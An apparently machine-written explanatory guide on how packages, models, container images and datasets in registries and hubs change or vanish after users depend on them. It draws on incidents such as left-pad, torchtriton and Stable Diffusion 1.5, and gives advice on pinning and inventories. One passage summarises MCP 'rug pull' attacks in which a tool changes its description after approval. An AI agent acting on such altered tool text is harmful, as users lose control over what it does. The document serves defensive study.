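# Rug pulls in model hubs and package registries: how trusted sources change or vanish, and how to protect what depends on them

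## What registries, hubs and mirrors do, and what a rug pull is

Most software projects use code written by other people. Developers get this code as packages from a registry, a service that stores published packages and distributes them by name and version. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI is the main one for Python. npm is the largest registry. In September 2024, it had more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025, *Pinning Is Futile*). A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a registry for AI models and datasets, where each item is usually a repository that keeps its history of changes. A mirror is a copy of all or part of a registry, and may be run by someone other than the registry's operator. A pull-through cache is a proxy that fetches an item from the registry on first request and keeps a copy for later requests.

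All of these services deliver content by name, and the people who depend on a name seldom control the content behind it. A rug pull happens when that content changes or disappears after users have come to depend on it, no matter who causes it. An author may delete a package, a thief may publish from a stolen account, or a stranger may register a name that its owner gave up. The user's own files don't change, but the next install fails or brings in something else.

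The next install may happen without anyone typing a command. AI coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code start many add-on tools through launchers (uvx for Python, npx for JavaScript) that fetch the tool's package by name. The company FutureSearch found that a malicious package had reached a developer's machine this way.

### One package install

npm's 2018 blog post *new pgp machinery* uses light-cycle 1.4.3 as an example. The number is a version, the label an author gives to one release. The npm client first fetches the package's metadata from the registry. This document lists every published version and its dependencies. The entry for 1.4.3 contains the web address of a compressed archive and the archive's content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. Here the hash begins "sFcuivsD". The client downloads the archive, computes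 the hash itself and compares the two.

The client then does the same for every package that the requested one needs, and for every package that those need. A project that asks for Fastify, a JavaScript web framework, also gets the packages Fastify is built on. These are transitive dependencies, present only because another dependency needs them. He and colleagues note that npm projects commonly have orders of magnitude more transitive dependencies than direct ones, so developers don't choose most of the packages they install.

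PyPI works in much the same way, but its rules are looser. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, an installer requests a project's page and receives a list of files, each with a URL and, ideally, a hash. The files may be hosted on any domain, and the installer may check all, some or none of the hashes. PyPI serves files from a domain of its own, but a private index that follows the same rules doesn't have to.

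Developers often request a range of versions instead of a specific one. In npm's notation, ^1.2.0 accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm writes this kind of range by default when a developer adds a dependency. *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example of a project that depends on fastify ^5.6.0, which may get 5.6.0 today and 5.7.0 or 5.8.1 later. A request for foo@latest is looser still, because npm's downloader determines which archive "latest" refers to at the time of the request. Both are mutable references, meaning that the content they deliver can change over time.

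A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every direct and indirect dependency. The entry for Fastify would hold the version 5.6.0 and the archive's address and hash. Later installs from the lockfile use that entry instead of choosing again from the range. However, according to npm's reference page for the format, *package-lock.json*, the name of npm's own host in a lockfile means "the currently configured registry". A client set up to use a mirror will therefore fetch from the mirror, even though the lockfile gives npm's address.

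### One model load

Suppose a program asks Hugging Face for the file pytorch_model.bin in julien-c/EsperBERTo-small. The part before the slash is the namespace, which decides who may publish under the name. The request also carries a revision, which can be any of three things:

- a branch, such as main, whose content changes whenever the owner adds to it;
- a tag, such as 2.4.0, a label that the owner attaches to one state of the repository;
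- a commit, one recorded state of the whole repository, with a 40-character identifier such as the one that begins "bbc77c81".

If the program names no revision, the library uses `main`, as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows. The hub returns the commit that `main` currently points to, the file's size, an identifier derived from its content, and a download address, which may be on another company's delivery network. The library then stores the file under that content identifier. In an example from Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, two commits of EsperBERTo-small have README files with different hashes but share the same 321 MB weights file, which is stored on disk only once.

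The published code, from a release before version 1.0, checks less than this storage scheme suggests. For a plain download, it compares the file's size with the size the hub announced but does not recompute the hash, so the hash in the file's name on disk is only what the hub reported. The code also follows redirects when a repository has moved to a new name, and one setting sends its requests to another host.

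Of the three kinds of revision, only the full commit identifier is fixed. In Git, the underlying version-control system, whoever controls a repository can normally move a tag to a different commit, even though people treat tags as fixed. GitHub (2025), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, announced an exception called "immutable releases". Once a publisher marks a release as immutable, nobody can change or delete its tag or files. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* dates the feature's general availability to October 28, 2025.

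### Who can change the answer

| Step | Package install | Model load | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to exact version | A range or "latest" becomes 5.6.0 | main becomes a commit | The author, a thief with the author's credentials, the operator of the registry or hub, the operator of a mirror |
| Exact version to file details | Metadata gives an address and a hash | The hub gives an address, a size and a hash | The operator of the registry or hub, the operator of a mirror |
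| Address to bytes | The client downloads the archive | The client downloads the weights | Whoever runs the host at that address, including anyone who gains control of its domain |

An author usually changes what users download by publishing a new release, since neither npm nor PyPI accepts a different file under a version and file name already in use. Anyone with the author's password or access token can do the same. In October 2021, attackers used a compromised npm token to publish new releases of UAParser.js with a cryptocurrency miner inside. The library had millions of weekly downloads. *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, a survey of recent incidents by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes this case among many others.

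A registry's operator has more power than any author because the operator controls the version list, the hash and the archive. A mirror's operator has the same power over everyone who installs through the mirror. Someone who takes over a domain that only hosts files has less power, because a client that got the hash elsewhere and checks it will detect a swapped file. If the domain hosts the registry or mirror itself, the new owner can also supply the metadata, including the hash.

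### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same ones somebody used to compute the hash. It doesn't show that they are safe, because a hash can be computed from malicious bytes too. The UAParser.js releases that contained the miner would have passed npm's check, as would the author's own releases. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, as Trail of Bits describes it, attackers inserted malicious code into the company's Orion software during compilation, and the company's legitimate update channels then delivered the signed result to thousands of organizations. If a customer had compared the download's hash with the vendor's, the two would have matched.

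The source of the hash also matters. An attacker who places a proxy between a user and the registry can build a malicious archive and put its hash in the metadata, and the client will accept both. npm described this attack in the 2018 post and began signing its hashes to prevent it. As npm acknowledged in the post ("You still have to trust us"), the signatures did not protect users from npm itself.

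A hash in a lockfile is better evidence than one in the registry's metadata because the client recorded it earlier. If someone later replaces both the archive and its metadata, the new archive will not match the recorded hash. The lockfile gives no protection if the content was already bad when the client recorded the hash. For example, a developer who creates a lockfile while a malicious release is the newest one in the allowed version range pins the project to that release.

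### Where the expression comes from

In *Who pulled the first rug?*, Holloway traces the idiom "to pull the rug from under" someone to an Iowa newspaper of 1928, the earliest use in the Oxford English Dictionary. Cryptocurrency traders turned it into a noun for a fraud in which a project's founders collect investors' money and disappear. Holloway dates this sense to a New York Times article of March 2022, cited in Wiktionary, but a slang dictionary's entry for *Rug pull* already had it in May 2021. One method listed in *From Viral to Void* (2026) is close to the software sense of the term. The founders use a proxy contract's upgrade mechanism to swap the code behind an address that investors already use.

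By April 2025, security researchers were applying the term "rug pull" to AI tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The company compared this attack to PyPI packages that turn harmful after their first upload. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that at first only sets a new picture but later does something unauthorized in the background without asking for consent again. *MCP-38* (2026) adds a slower variant made up of small changes, none of which would raise an alarm on its own.

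These descriptions mostly assume a malicious provider. The definition at the start of this section leaves out motive, because a build still breaks when an author deletes a package for good reasons. The definition also excludes a use of the term common in open-source circles, where it refers to a change of licence. Slashdot's *As Companies Try 'Open Source Rug Pull', Open Source Foundations Considered Helpful* quotes the co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk on companies that build a community around open-source code and then switch to a restrictive licence. The switch changes what users may do with the software, but the same name can continue to deliver the same files.

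Typosquatting, unlike a rug pull, lures the victim to a new name. In 2022 an attacker published rustdecimal on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, to catch people who wanted rust_decimal. Careful spelling protects against typosquatting but not against a rug pull, whose victim typed the right name, perhaps years ago.

### Four cases and two harms

The simplest case is withdrawal, in which someone removes the content, as the author of left-pad, a tiny npm package, did in 2016. There are milder forms: a publisher on PyPI can "yank" a file, after which installers should skip it except in specific circumstances, and a registry can quarantine a suspected package, blocking downloads while the package is examined. Withdrawal can also go unnoticed for a while. Hugging Face's older download code uses a cached copy when the hub no longer has the repository, so a developer's laptop may keep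 loading a model that a new server cannot download.

If an owner deletes an account and the service lets someone else register its name, every old reference to Owner/Model leads to a stranger's repository. An attacker can also claim a name that was never registered publicly. In 2022, the nightly builds of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, depended on a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. An attacker published a package with the same name on PyPI, which took precedence, and the nightly builds contained malware for five days.

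Content can also change while the name stays with the same project. In 2025 an attacker moved the v1 tag of reviewdog/actions-setup, a reusable step for GitHub's build automation, to a malicious commit that dumped secrets. Attackers later did the same to tags of Trivy, a security scanner. This can also happen without any theft, when a maintainer turns malicious or hands the project to someone who does. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) attributes the danger in such transfers to maintainers and registries who assume a new owner means well.

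Finally, an attacker may compromise the registry or mirror and alter many packages or models at once, even if no author has made a mistake. According to the same 2020 work, attacks on registries are hard to launch and rarely seen. That judgement is six years old and does not indicate how well a small organization runs its mirror.

A rug pull can take wanted functionality away from a dependent system or introduce bad behaviour, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes both harms. Lost functionality is usually obvious, but a system may give no sign that it is running someone else's content. Users of reviewdog's v1 tag, for example, got the malicious version without changing their own files. An abandoned name can cause both harms in turn. Builds fail while nobody holds the name, then succeed again once a stranger registers it, and an operator could easily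 mistake this for a repair.

A client that checks a download against a hash recorded earlier will refuse an altered file, so a change that would otherwise be hidden stops the install. Getting the system running again then requires a copy of the original file, because the file can't be rebuilt from its hash.

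## Finding which references can change

A recorded hash protects only the reference it belongs to, so before relying on hashes, someone has to list everything the system fetches from outside and work out how the content behind each name could change. It helps to build the list in the order the system fetches things, because each stage leaves traces in different files.

### Listing what the system fetches

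Build-time references appear in several files. The project's dependency files list its direct packages, and its lockfile, if it has one, lists the transitive ones (the packages those depend on). The Dockerfile, a recipe for a container image (a bundle of a program and the software it needs), names a base image to build on. Workflow files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build automation, name reusable steps called actions. Shell scripts need a separate check because a line that downloads an installer or runs `pip install` may bypass the lockfile.

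An AI service often downloads a model's weights, configuration and tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers a model reads) when it starts, so a restart can bring in new content even if nobody has rebuilt the service. Other downloads happen only while the system is running, such as when an assistant launches a tool through npx or uvx, a rarely used feature loads its own model, or a nightly job reads files from a list of web addresses.

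Reading files finds only the references that someone wrote down in a recognizable form. You can find others by running the system on a clean machine with an empty cache and logging its outgoing connections. The cache has to be empty because a library that finds a copy on disk may never contact the hub. For GitHub Actions, the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* recommends Harden-Runner, a StepSecurity tool that records what a build machine connects to. A log still misses connections made only by optional features that nobody used during the test.

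For each reference, the inventory should list the exact name, the file and line where it appears, the stage at which the system fetches it, and who controls the name. The next step is to sort the references by how easily their content can change.

### Sorting the references

Branches, "latest" labels, version ranges and requests that name no version are designed to change what they point to. The content at a plain web address can also change, because the server returns whatever file its operator has put there.

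Git tags and container tags can be moved in practice. In the Trivy attack of March 19, 2026, someone with stolen credentials moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the GitHub action that runs the Trivy scanner, according to the Eclipse Foundation. Some tags are meant to move. According to GitHub's security roadmap (2026), maintainers of actions typically point a tag at the latest commit of a major or minor release. An inventory should therefore list `v5` as moving by design and `v5.0.1` as movable in practice.

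A published version on npm or PyPI can usually be deleted but not changed. In June 2024, the maintainers of PySimpleGUI, a Python library with about 25,000 downloads a day, deleted nearly all its earlier releases when they changed its licence (Woodruff and Challande, 2024, *PEP 763*).

The safest references identify content by hash, such as a lockfile entry with a hash, a full Git commit hash, or a container digest (the hash of an image). The content can still disappear. On Hugging Face, a full commit hash gives a weaker guarantee than a lockfile hash when the client checks only a file's size.

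### What each registry allows

Whether an exact version stays fixed depends on the registry's rules, which can change. In October 2024, Woodruff and Challande listed crates.io, which Rust's package manager Cargo uses, as a registry that didn't let users delete anything. By February 2025, owners could delete whole crates (Rust's word for packages) under certain conditions, as Bieniek announced in *crates.io* (2025). Rust's *Publishing on crates.io* still describes published code as impossible to delete. The same page rules out using a taken name for another crate, but it's unclear whether that applies to a deleted crate's name.

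A PyPI release can gain new files after it is published. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, nobody can reuse a file name, even after deleting and recreating the project. But one release may contain several files for different operating systems and processors, and until July 2026, anyone with a project's publishing rights could add another file to a release of any age. A user who had pinned the version but not the hash might then have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old, according to *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap. To see whether the limit would disrupt honest projects, it checked the top 15,000 packages and found that only 56 had added a build for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI advises users not to rely on the limit for now, because no standard defines it yet.

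The deletion rules of npm and crates.io protect packages that other public packages need, but a company's private application doesn't count as a dependent. If the company installs packages through a pull-through cache, most of its installs don't count as downloads either. A small package that is vital to one company can therefore meet every condition for deletion. PyPI sets no such conditions. Woodruff and Challande proposed limiting deletion to the first 72 hours after upload, but they withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion suggested that Python's formal proposal process was the wrong place to set PyPI's policy.

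The Go programming language has no central registry for uploads. Authors publish a module by tagging its source repository, and a mirror run by Google keeps a copy. A separate database records the module's checksum, which serves as its content hash. Denbraver (2025), in *Crafting a Package Deletion Policy*, writes that the mirror's copy remains if the author deletes the repository. But the Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* says that the mirror doesn't keep every module forever, and that a module without a suitable licence may vanish once its original source is gone. The checksum stays in the database even then, so Go's default tools can still detect a replacement. Hockman (2019) describes the contents of each module version as immutable, but a user can turn off the mirror and the checksum database.

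If a publisher makes a GitHub release immutable, they can still delete it and then its tag, but nobody can reuse that tag, even in a new repository with the same name (GitHub, *Immutable releases*). When an account is renamed, GitHub permanently retires the old names of its popular repositories (GitHub, *Username reference*). Hugging Face has been less strict about old names. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the namespace of a deleted account.

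The table below gives the full rules. "Undated" marks documentation without a publication date. Its owner may revise it at any time, so those cells are worth rechecking before you rely on them.

| Source of content | Can someone overwrite a published version? | Can someone delete it? | Can someone reuse the name? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | No, even after deletion | Within 72 hours if no public package depends on it; later only with no dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner | Yes, 24 hours after removal of the whole package, but not with an old version number | npm, undated |
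| PyPI | Not an existing file, but publishers can add files for 14 days | Yes, an owner can at any time | Yes, any user can after deletion of the project, but not with an old file name | PyPI, undated; PyPI, July 2026 |
| Cargo (crates.io) | No | Whole crates only: within 72 hours, or with a single owner, no dependents and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication | Unclear for deleted crates | Rust, undated; Bieniek, February 2025 |
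| Go modules | No, with the default mirror and checksum database | The author can delete the source; the mirror usually keeps a copy | Depends on the host of the source; old checksums remain | Go team, undated; Hockman, August 2019 |
| Container images | By tag, yes; by digest, no | Depends on the registry | Depends on the registry; GitHub retires the names of public images with over 5,000 downloads when an account is renamed | Eclipse Foundation, undated; GitHub, undated |
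| GitHub Actions | By branch or ordinary tag, yes; by commit or immutable release, no | Yes | After an account rename, not if the action is on GitHub's Marketplace or the repository had over 100 clones or 100 Actions uses in the previous week | GitHub and GitHub, both undated |
| Hugging Face repositories | By branch or tag, yes; by full commit, no | Yes | Yes, after deletion of the owner's account | Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025 |
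| Datasets listed as web addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the domain's registration lapses | No registry sets rules |

Where the answer in a cell depends on the registry or host, it is safer to assume that the content can be deleted and the name reused until that service's documentation rules this out.

### Where references hide

A search for download commands misses many references. Saraf and Balassiano searched open-source code on GitHub for calls that fetch Hugging Face models, then checked whether each model's owner still existed. They found thousands of repositories that used names a stranger could claim. Some of the names were default arguments, which a script uses when the person running it doesn't choose a model. For example, a script may call `from_pretrained(args.model_name)` while the name is set far away, in the code that reads command-line options.

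Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in documentation, example notebooks and model cards (the description pages of models). They advise searching comments and docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python code. A name in a comment fetches nothing by itself, but it belongs in the inventory because people copy examples into working code.

Loading one model can take several requests, each with its own revision. A developer may pin the weights to a commit but load the tokenizer from `main`, or download a configuration file without specifying a revision. An adapter, a small set of weights that modifies a larger base model, usually names that base model in its configuration file. Pinning the adapter's repository to a commit fixes the name, but the base model it refers to can still change.

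Similarly, an action pinned to a commit may start a container tagged `latest`, install Python packages without fixed versions, or call another action by its tag. A workflow file that pins every action to a full commit can therefore still run new code. The Eclipse Foundation reports that the security company BoostSecurity found this kind of problem in 32% of the top-starred actions on GitHub's Marketplace. The scanner poutine has a rule that flags such actions. In March 2026, GitHub announced a lock section for workflow files that would record the commit of every direct and nested action, and aimed to make it generally available in six months. Going by GitHub's description, the section would not by itself pin the packages or images that an action downloads.

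Cloud catalogues can hide a model's original source. Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's data-science site Kaggle all offer models from Hugging Face, and a customer can deploy one without typing its Hugging Face name. The inventory should record the catalogue entry, the repository behind it, and whether the catalogue keeps its own copy or fetches the model at each deployment.

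### How common unpinned models are

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel measured how often developers leave Hugging Face references open to change. They found that 1,668 of the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub used the Transformers library, Hugging Face's main package for loading models. They rated 1,618 of these unsafe, 48 partially safe and 2 safe. The problem calls were in 15,320 files.

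The published headline figure is 99%, but 1,618 of 1,668 is 97%. Adding the partially safe repositories brings the share to 99.9%, so the headline figure probably includes them. Hinds and Kammel don't define "partially safe" alongside the results, but it presumably means that a repository pins some of its calls but not others.

Hinds and Kammel used static analysis, in which a program examines source code without running it. This works well here because you can often tell from the call itself whether a reference can change. They count a call as unsafe if it has no revision, or if the revision is a branch such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0`, and as safe if it has a full commit identifier. They apply this rule to models, tokenizers, datasets and single files.

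Static analysis can't easily establish whether anyone runs the code, or what happens when they do. A call in an abandoned tutorial looks the same as one in a hospital's software. The model name may be a variable that holds the path to a local folder, and a pinned revision may sit in a settings file that the scanner doesn't read. Many libraries also let their users choose the model, so the library's author has no particular commit to pin. The study sampled popular public repositories, which may differ from the private code that companies run. It is strong evidence that developers rarely write a commit into these calls, but much weaker evidence for Hinds and Kammel's broader claim that most AI systems using Transformers are exposed. It doesn't measure how many of those systems have received altered models.

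Scanners can also miss risks. A call that includes a commit identifier looks safe, but an offline scanner can't tell whether that commit contains a malicious model or still exists. A scan of Python calls also won't find a base model named in an adapter's configuration, or a model chosen through a cloud catalogue's web page.

Hinds and Kammel turned their test into a check for Bandit, an open-source security scanner for Python. Bandit parses each Python file into a syntax tree and runs its checks on that tree. The new check flags Hugging Face loading calls that lack a secure revision. It doesn't need to download anything, because a commit identifier is recognizable as a string of hexadecimal digits. The command `bandit -r your_codebase/` scans a whole directory. Each warning identifies a line to add to the inventory, but someone still has to find out what that line fetches in practice.

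### A short sample inventory

Suppose a small company runs a service that sorts customers' emails. GitHub Actions builds the service into a container, and the service downloads its model when it starts. The names below are invented, except `actions/checkout` and the Python image.

| Reference | Where it appears | Stage | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout@v5` | Workflow file | Build | Moving by design |
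| `example/scan-action` at a full commit | Workflow file | Build | Identified by hash, but starts an image tagged `latest` |
| `python:3.13.1-slim` | Dockerfile | Build | Movable in practice |
| `webkit-example>=2.1` | Dependency file | Build | Moving by design |
| `mailtools-example==1.4.2`, no hash, two years old | Dependency file | Build | Fixed but deletable |
| `example/classifier` at a full commit | Model-loading code | Start-up | Identified by hash |
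| Tokenizer from `example/classifier`, no revision | Model-loading code | Start-up | Moving by design |
| `other-example/translator`, no revision | Default argument | First email in a foreign language | Moving by design |
| A list of blocked senders at a web address | Nightly script | While running | Moving by design |

The classifier is pinned to a full commit, but its tokenizer, which comes from the same repository, follows `main`. A reviewer who checked only the classifier might call the model pinned. If the owner updates both the weights and the tokenizer, the service will combine the old weights with the new tokenizer at its next restart. It might then put emails in the wrong folders without crashing, and nobody would find a change in the company's own code.

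A network log made with only English emails would miss the translator, but a search for default arguments would find it. The scan action's line in the workflow file looks safe, but a log of the build would show the extra image. Someone would still need to read the action's own files to learn that the image's tag can move. Of the nine references, only the classifier's weights are pinned to a full commit and have no known mutable download behind them, and they still depend on the hub keeping the repository.

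Ordinary code changes add new references, so the list soon goes out of date. Running Bandit on every proposed change catches new Hugging Face calls that don't specify a commit, and zizmor, a scanner for GitHub workflows, catches unpinned actions. GitHub can also make workflows fail if they use an action without specifying its full commit hash. But the Eclipse Foundation warns that this setting still lets a project refer to a reusable workflow, a whole build procedure stored in another repository, by its tag.

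## Planning for a package or model that is withdrawn

Whoever keeps the inventory also needs to know what each withdrawal would break and where a replacement could come from, because a hash can't restore a file the registry has stopped serving.

### The left-pad deletion

In early 2016, the messaging company Kik wanted to publish a package called kik on npm, but the programmer Azer Koçulu already had a package by that name. They couldn't agree, and the emails Kik later published mention lawyers, according to JavaScript Weekly. Kik asked npm to settle the matter. npm said it gave Kik the name because many people typing `npm install kik` would be confused to get something unrelated to the messaging app. The transfer alone would have broken nothing, because Koçulu's old versions would have stayed on the registry and Kik's would have started at a new major version number.

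On March 22, Koçulu deleted kik and 272 other packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, which adds characters to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a set length. Denbraver describes it as about a dozen lines of code with over 15 million downloads. The rest happened in one afternoon, Pacific Time:

- Shortly after 2:30, npm began to see hundreds of failed installs a minute.
- Within ten minutes, a developer named Cameron Westland published a working copy of left-pad as version 1.0.0. The errors continued, because Babel (a JavaScript compiler) and Atom (a text editor) both used a package called line-numbers, which asked for exactly version 0.0.3.
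- At 4:05, npm announced that it would restore 0.0.3 from a backup, although its rules didn't let anyone republish a deleted version.
- By 4:55, the old version was back.

Kik's own builds broke too. Even after the repair, some developers may have had to clear npm's local cache before their projects would build, judging by the advice in a news report carried by Node Weekly (2016).

The line-numbers package required an exact version of left-pad, which protected its users from changes to left-pad but not from its removal, and kept them from using Westland's replacement. A loose enough version range would have let them install his copy within ten minutes, but it would have let in a malicious copy just as quickly. That risk is why some volunteers published empty packages under the other deleted names that afternoon.

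### The rules that followed, and their gaps

The following week, npm restricted deletion. Authors could still remove a version less than 24 hours old. For anything older, they had to ask npm's support staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other packages. Some developers promptly published packages that depended on everything in the registry, so that nobody could delete anything. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) records that npm removed these packages on March 30. In December 2023, a package called "everything" blocked deletions in the same way, according to Woodruff and Challande.

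npm explained its 2016 policy with an invented example. A consultancy has used a package called superfoo in its private applications for years, no public package depends on superfoo, and its author wants it gone. npm's support staff deprecate the package instead of deleting it, and the consultancy sees the warning and republishes the code under another name. This outcome depends on npm's staff intervening. Since January 2020, authors have been able to delete such packages themselves if the packages meet the conditions in the table above, a change that npm (2020) made because so many people were asking for deletions. If superfoo met those conditions, the consultancy might now learn of the deletion from a failed build.

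Even when a registry limits authors' ability to remove packages, its operator can still remove them. On January 6, 2018, npm's systems for detecting spam and malware led it to wrongly remove a user called floatdrop and block all of that user's packages, some of which many projects depended on. In its first notice, npm (2018) reported that 97 packages were unavailable for about half an hour and 9 more for about three hours.

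PyPI still lets owners delete packages at will, and Woodruff and Challande list several accidents. In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of PyPI's "critical" label, without realizing that this would also remove every past release. The deletion broke pytest, a widely used testing tool, until PyPI's administrators restored the files. In April 2023, the maintainers of codecov deleted their package after a long deprecation period. Many users had missed the warnings because they appeared only in automated build logs. The maintainers then recreated the project with one new release, so builds pinned to an older version stayed broken, much as with left-pad 1.0.0.

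### A withdrawn model

On August 29, 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of code and models that nobody was actively maintaining. Stanford researchers had linked the model to the production of explicit images, and a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway days before the removal why it was still available. It is unclear from Runway's statement whether this pressure led to the removal.

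Programs that requested `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5` got a "not found" error. Specifying a full commit identifier would not have helped, because the whole repository was gone. The error was easy to misread. In 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked Hugging Face to reset a licence approval because the page for accepting the licence wouldn't load.

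Other people soon uploaded copies. The most popular one had 2.36 million downloads in late 2025, and Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* lists a single team member for the account that holds it. Many users had therefore moved from a company's repository to one that may depend on one person. Another archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a weights file that it describes as having the same hash as Runway's. Only users who recorded the original hash can check this without trusting the uploader. The archive also has a smaller version in a different number format, whose hash can't match the original even if the conversion was done faithfully.

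Owners can also delete one file and leave the repository in place. The publisher of a model called Ornith-1.0-35B deleted one compressed version of its weights, which broke the model's entry in the app store of Olares, a system for running software on one's own hardware. In the forum thread *Model Consoles*, Olares told users that copies they had already downloaded would keep working. The publisher removed the file with an ordinary commit, so anyone who pinned the previous commit should still have been able to download it, unless the publisher also rewrote the repository's history. Pinning a commit couldn't have helped Runway's users, however.

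### Withdrawn container images

Bitnami, a Broadcom business, built container images of popular open-source programs and gave them away on Docker Hub, a public image registry. In August 2025, it was preparing to delete this catalogue, mainly because of cost, according to *How to prepare for the Bitnami Changes coming soon* (Rueda Borrego, 2025). Users could pay for a subscription or switch to an archive called Bitnami Legacy, which would get no security fixes and which Bitnami didn't plan to keep for long. Rueda Borrego strongly recommended that anyone who chose the archive copy the images to a private registry. The source code stayed on GitHub, so users could also build the images themselves.

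Bitnami postponed the deletion from August 28 to September 29 and scheduled "brownouts", in which ten images at a time would be unavailable for a day or so. The brownouts let users discover a dependency while they could still get the image back. Bitnami couldn't predict when each image would be deleted, because it had 84 terabytes of content to work through.

Bitnami planned to refill the old address with hardened images that had the same names but used a different version of Linux. A reference by name could therefore fail for a while and then start delivering a different system. A reference by digest would keep failing, which is safer, but someone would still have to find the old image.

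Software built on Bitnami's images had the same problem. GitLab, a software development platform, used them in its installation package for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. GitLab's *Bitnami chart usage after recent change of image repository* warned that unpatched versions would fail to deploy after September 29. The patched versions used Bitnami Legacy, which GitLab called a temporary solution.

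A withdrawn image can go unnoticed for weeks on Kubernetes, which by default downloads an image only if the machine doesn't already have a copy. Existing machines keep working. Lucidworks' *Prevent image pull failures due to Bitnami deprecation in Fusion* explains that the failure appears when Kubernetes starts a container on a new machine. This commonly happens when a service expands to handle more work, so the missing image can prevent it from adding capacity when it needs to.

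### A withdrawn dataset

LAION-5B was a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it down at once. In its notice, LAION (2023) described the takedown as temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that EU law required the immediate deletion of such material.

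The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024, more than eight months later. LAION (2024) had obtained lists of hashes of known abuse images from child-protection organizations and compared them with hashes of the images in its dataset. This identified 2,236 links to remove without anyone having to open them. LAION could make this comparison because it had computed the dataset's hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from slipping false images into it.

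The new dataset has about 5.5 billion links and comes in two versions, one more strictly filtered. Both require users to state their affiliation and agree to conditions on Hugging Face, so a script that downloaded LAION-5B without logging in will need a login as well as a new address. Experiments on the new data may also give slightly different results.

Researchers who had kept the original dataset could go on working, but their copies contained links to illegal material, and they may have had the images too. LAION urged them to switch to the new version or to compare their copy with it and delete any links missing from the new one. The missing links include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which are illegal. A private copy remains available after the source is withdrawn, but its owner still has to follow news about the source.

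### How often models disappear

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models disappear from Hugging Face. The study took 17 weekly snapshots of the hub between March 12 and July 2, 2025, and counted a model as deleted if it was missing from the next snapshot. The hub had 1.82 million models in late June. In an average week, 27,311 models appeared and 6,190 disappeared.

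A loss of 6,190 models a week out of 1.82 million is about 0.34%. If every model faced that same risk every week, about 16% would disappear within a year (1 − 0.9966^52). The same calculation for smaller groups shows that the risk varies. Here, a base model is one from which somebody has derived another, for example by further training (fine-tuning), merging or compression (quantization). A family is all the models that descend from one original.

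| Group | Models, June 2025 | Deleted per week | Weekly rate | Yearly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,817,398 | 6,190 | 0.34% | 16% |
| Models with no recorded relatives | 1,251,376 | 4,367 | 0.35% | 17% |
| Base models | 49,648 | 127 | 0.26% | 12% |
| Ten largest families | 173,593 | 238 | 0.14% | 7% |

The rates are my own arithmetic from Chen and colleagues' counts.

 

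Even these groups mix famous models with abandoned experiments, and Chen and colleagues don't break the deletions down by age or number of downloads. Many of the deleted models were probably short-lived tests. npm's support team spent most of a typical week on deletion requests, many of them from people who had published test packages, according to npm's *Incident report* (2018). An established model is therefore probably safer than the 16% suggests, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 was two years old and very popular when Runway removed it. The method also presumably counts renamed or private models as deleted, and it misses any model uploaded and deleted between two snapshots.

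Withdrawals also come in groups. Koçulu deleted 273 packages at once, and Bitnami planned to clear a whole catalogue. A company that uses ten models from one owner could lose all ten in a day, so it should plan for losing them together.

The 127 base models deleted in an average week had 299 direct descendants. Their deletion disrupted 1,440 chains of models, each derived from the one before, and left 528 downstream models untraceable. Many of those 528 probably still run, because a fully fine-tuned or quantized model normally has its own complete weights. An adapter needs its base model's weights, so it fails for anyone who doesn't have a copy of them. Chen and colleagues counted adapters as fine-tuned models, so their figures don't show how many of the 528 stopped working. They also relied on developers to declare parent models. About a third of the derived models in their sample of 378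 popular text-generation models didn't name one, so the true number of affected models is probably higher.

These averages come from weeks in which no base model with very many descendants disappeared. A deleted base model had two or three direct descendants on average, whereas Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, had 32,497.

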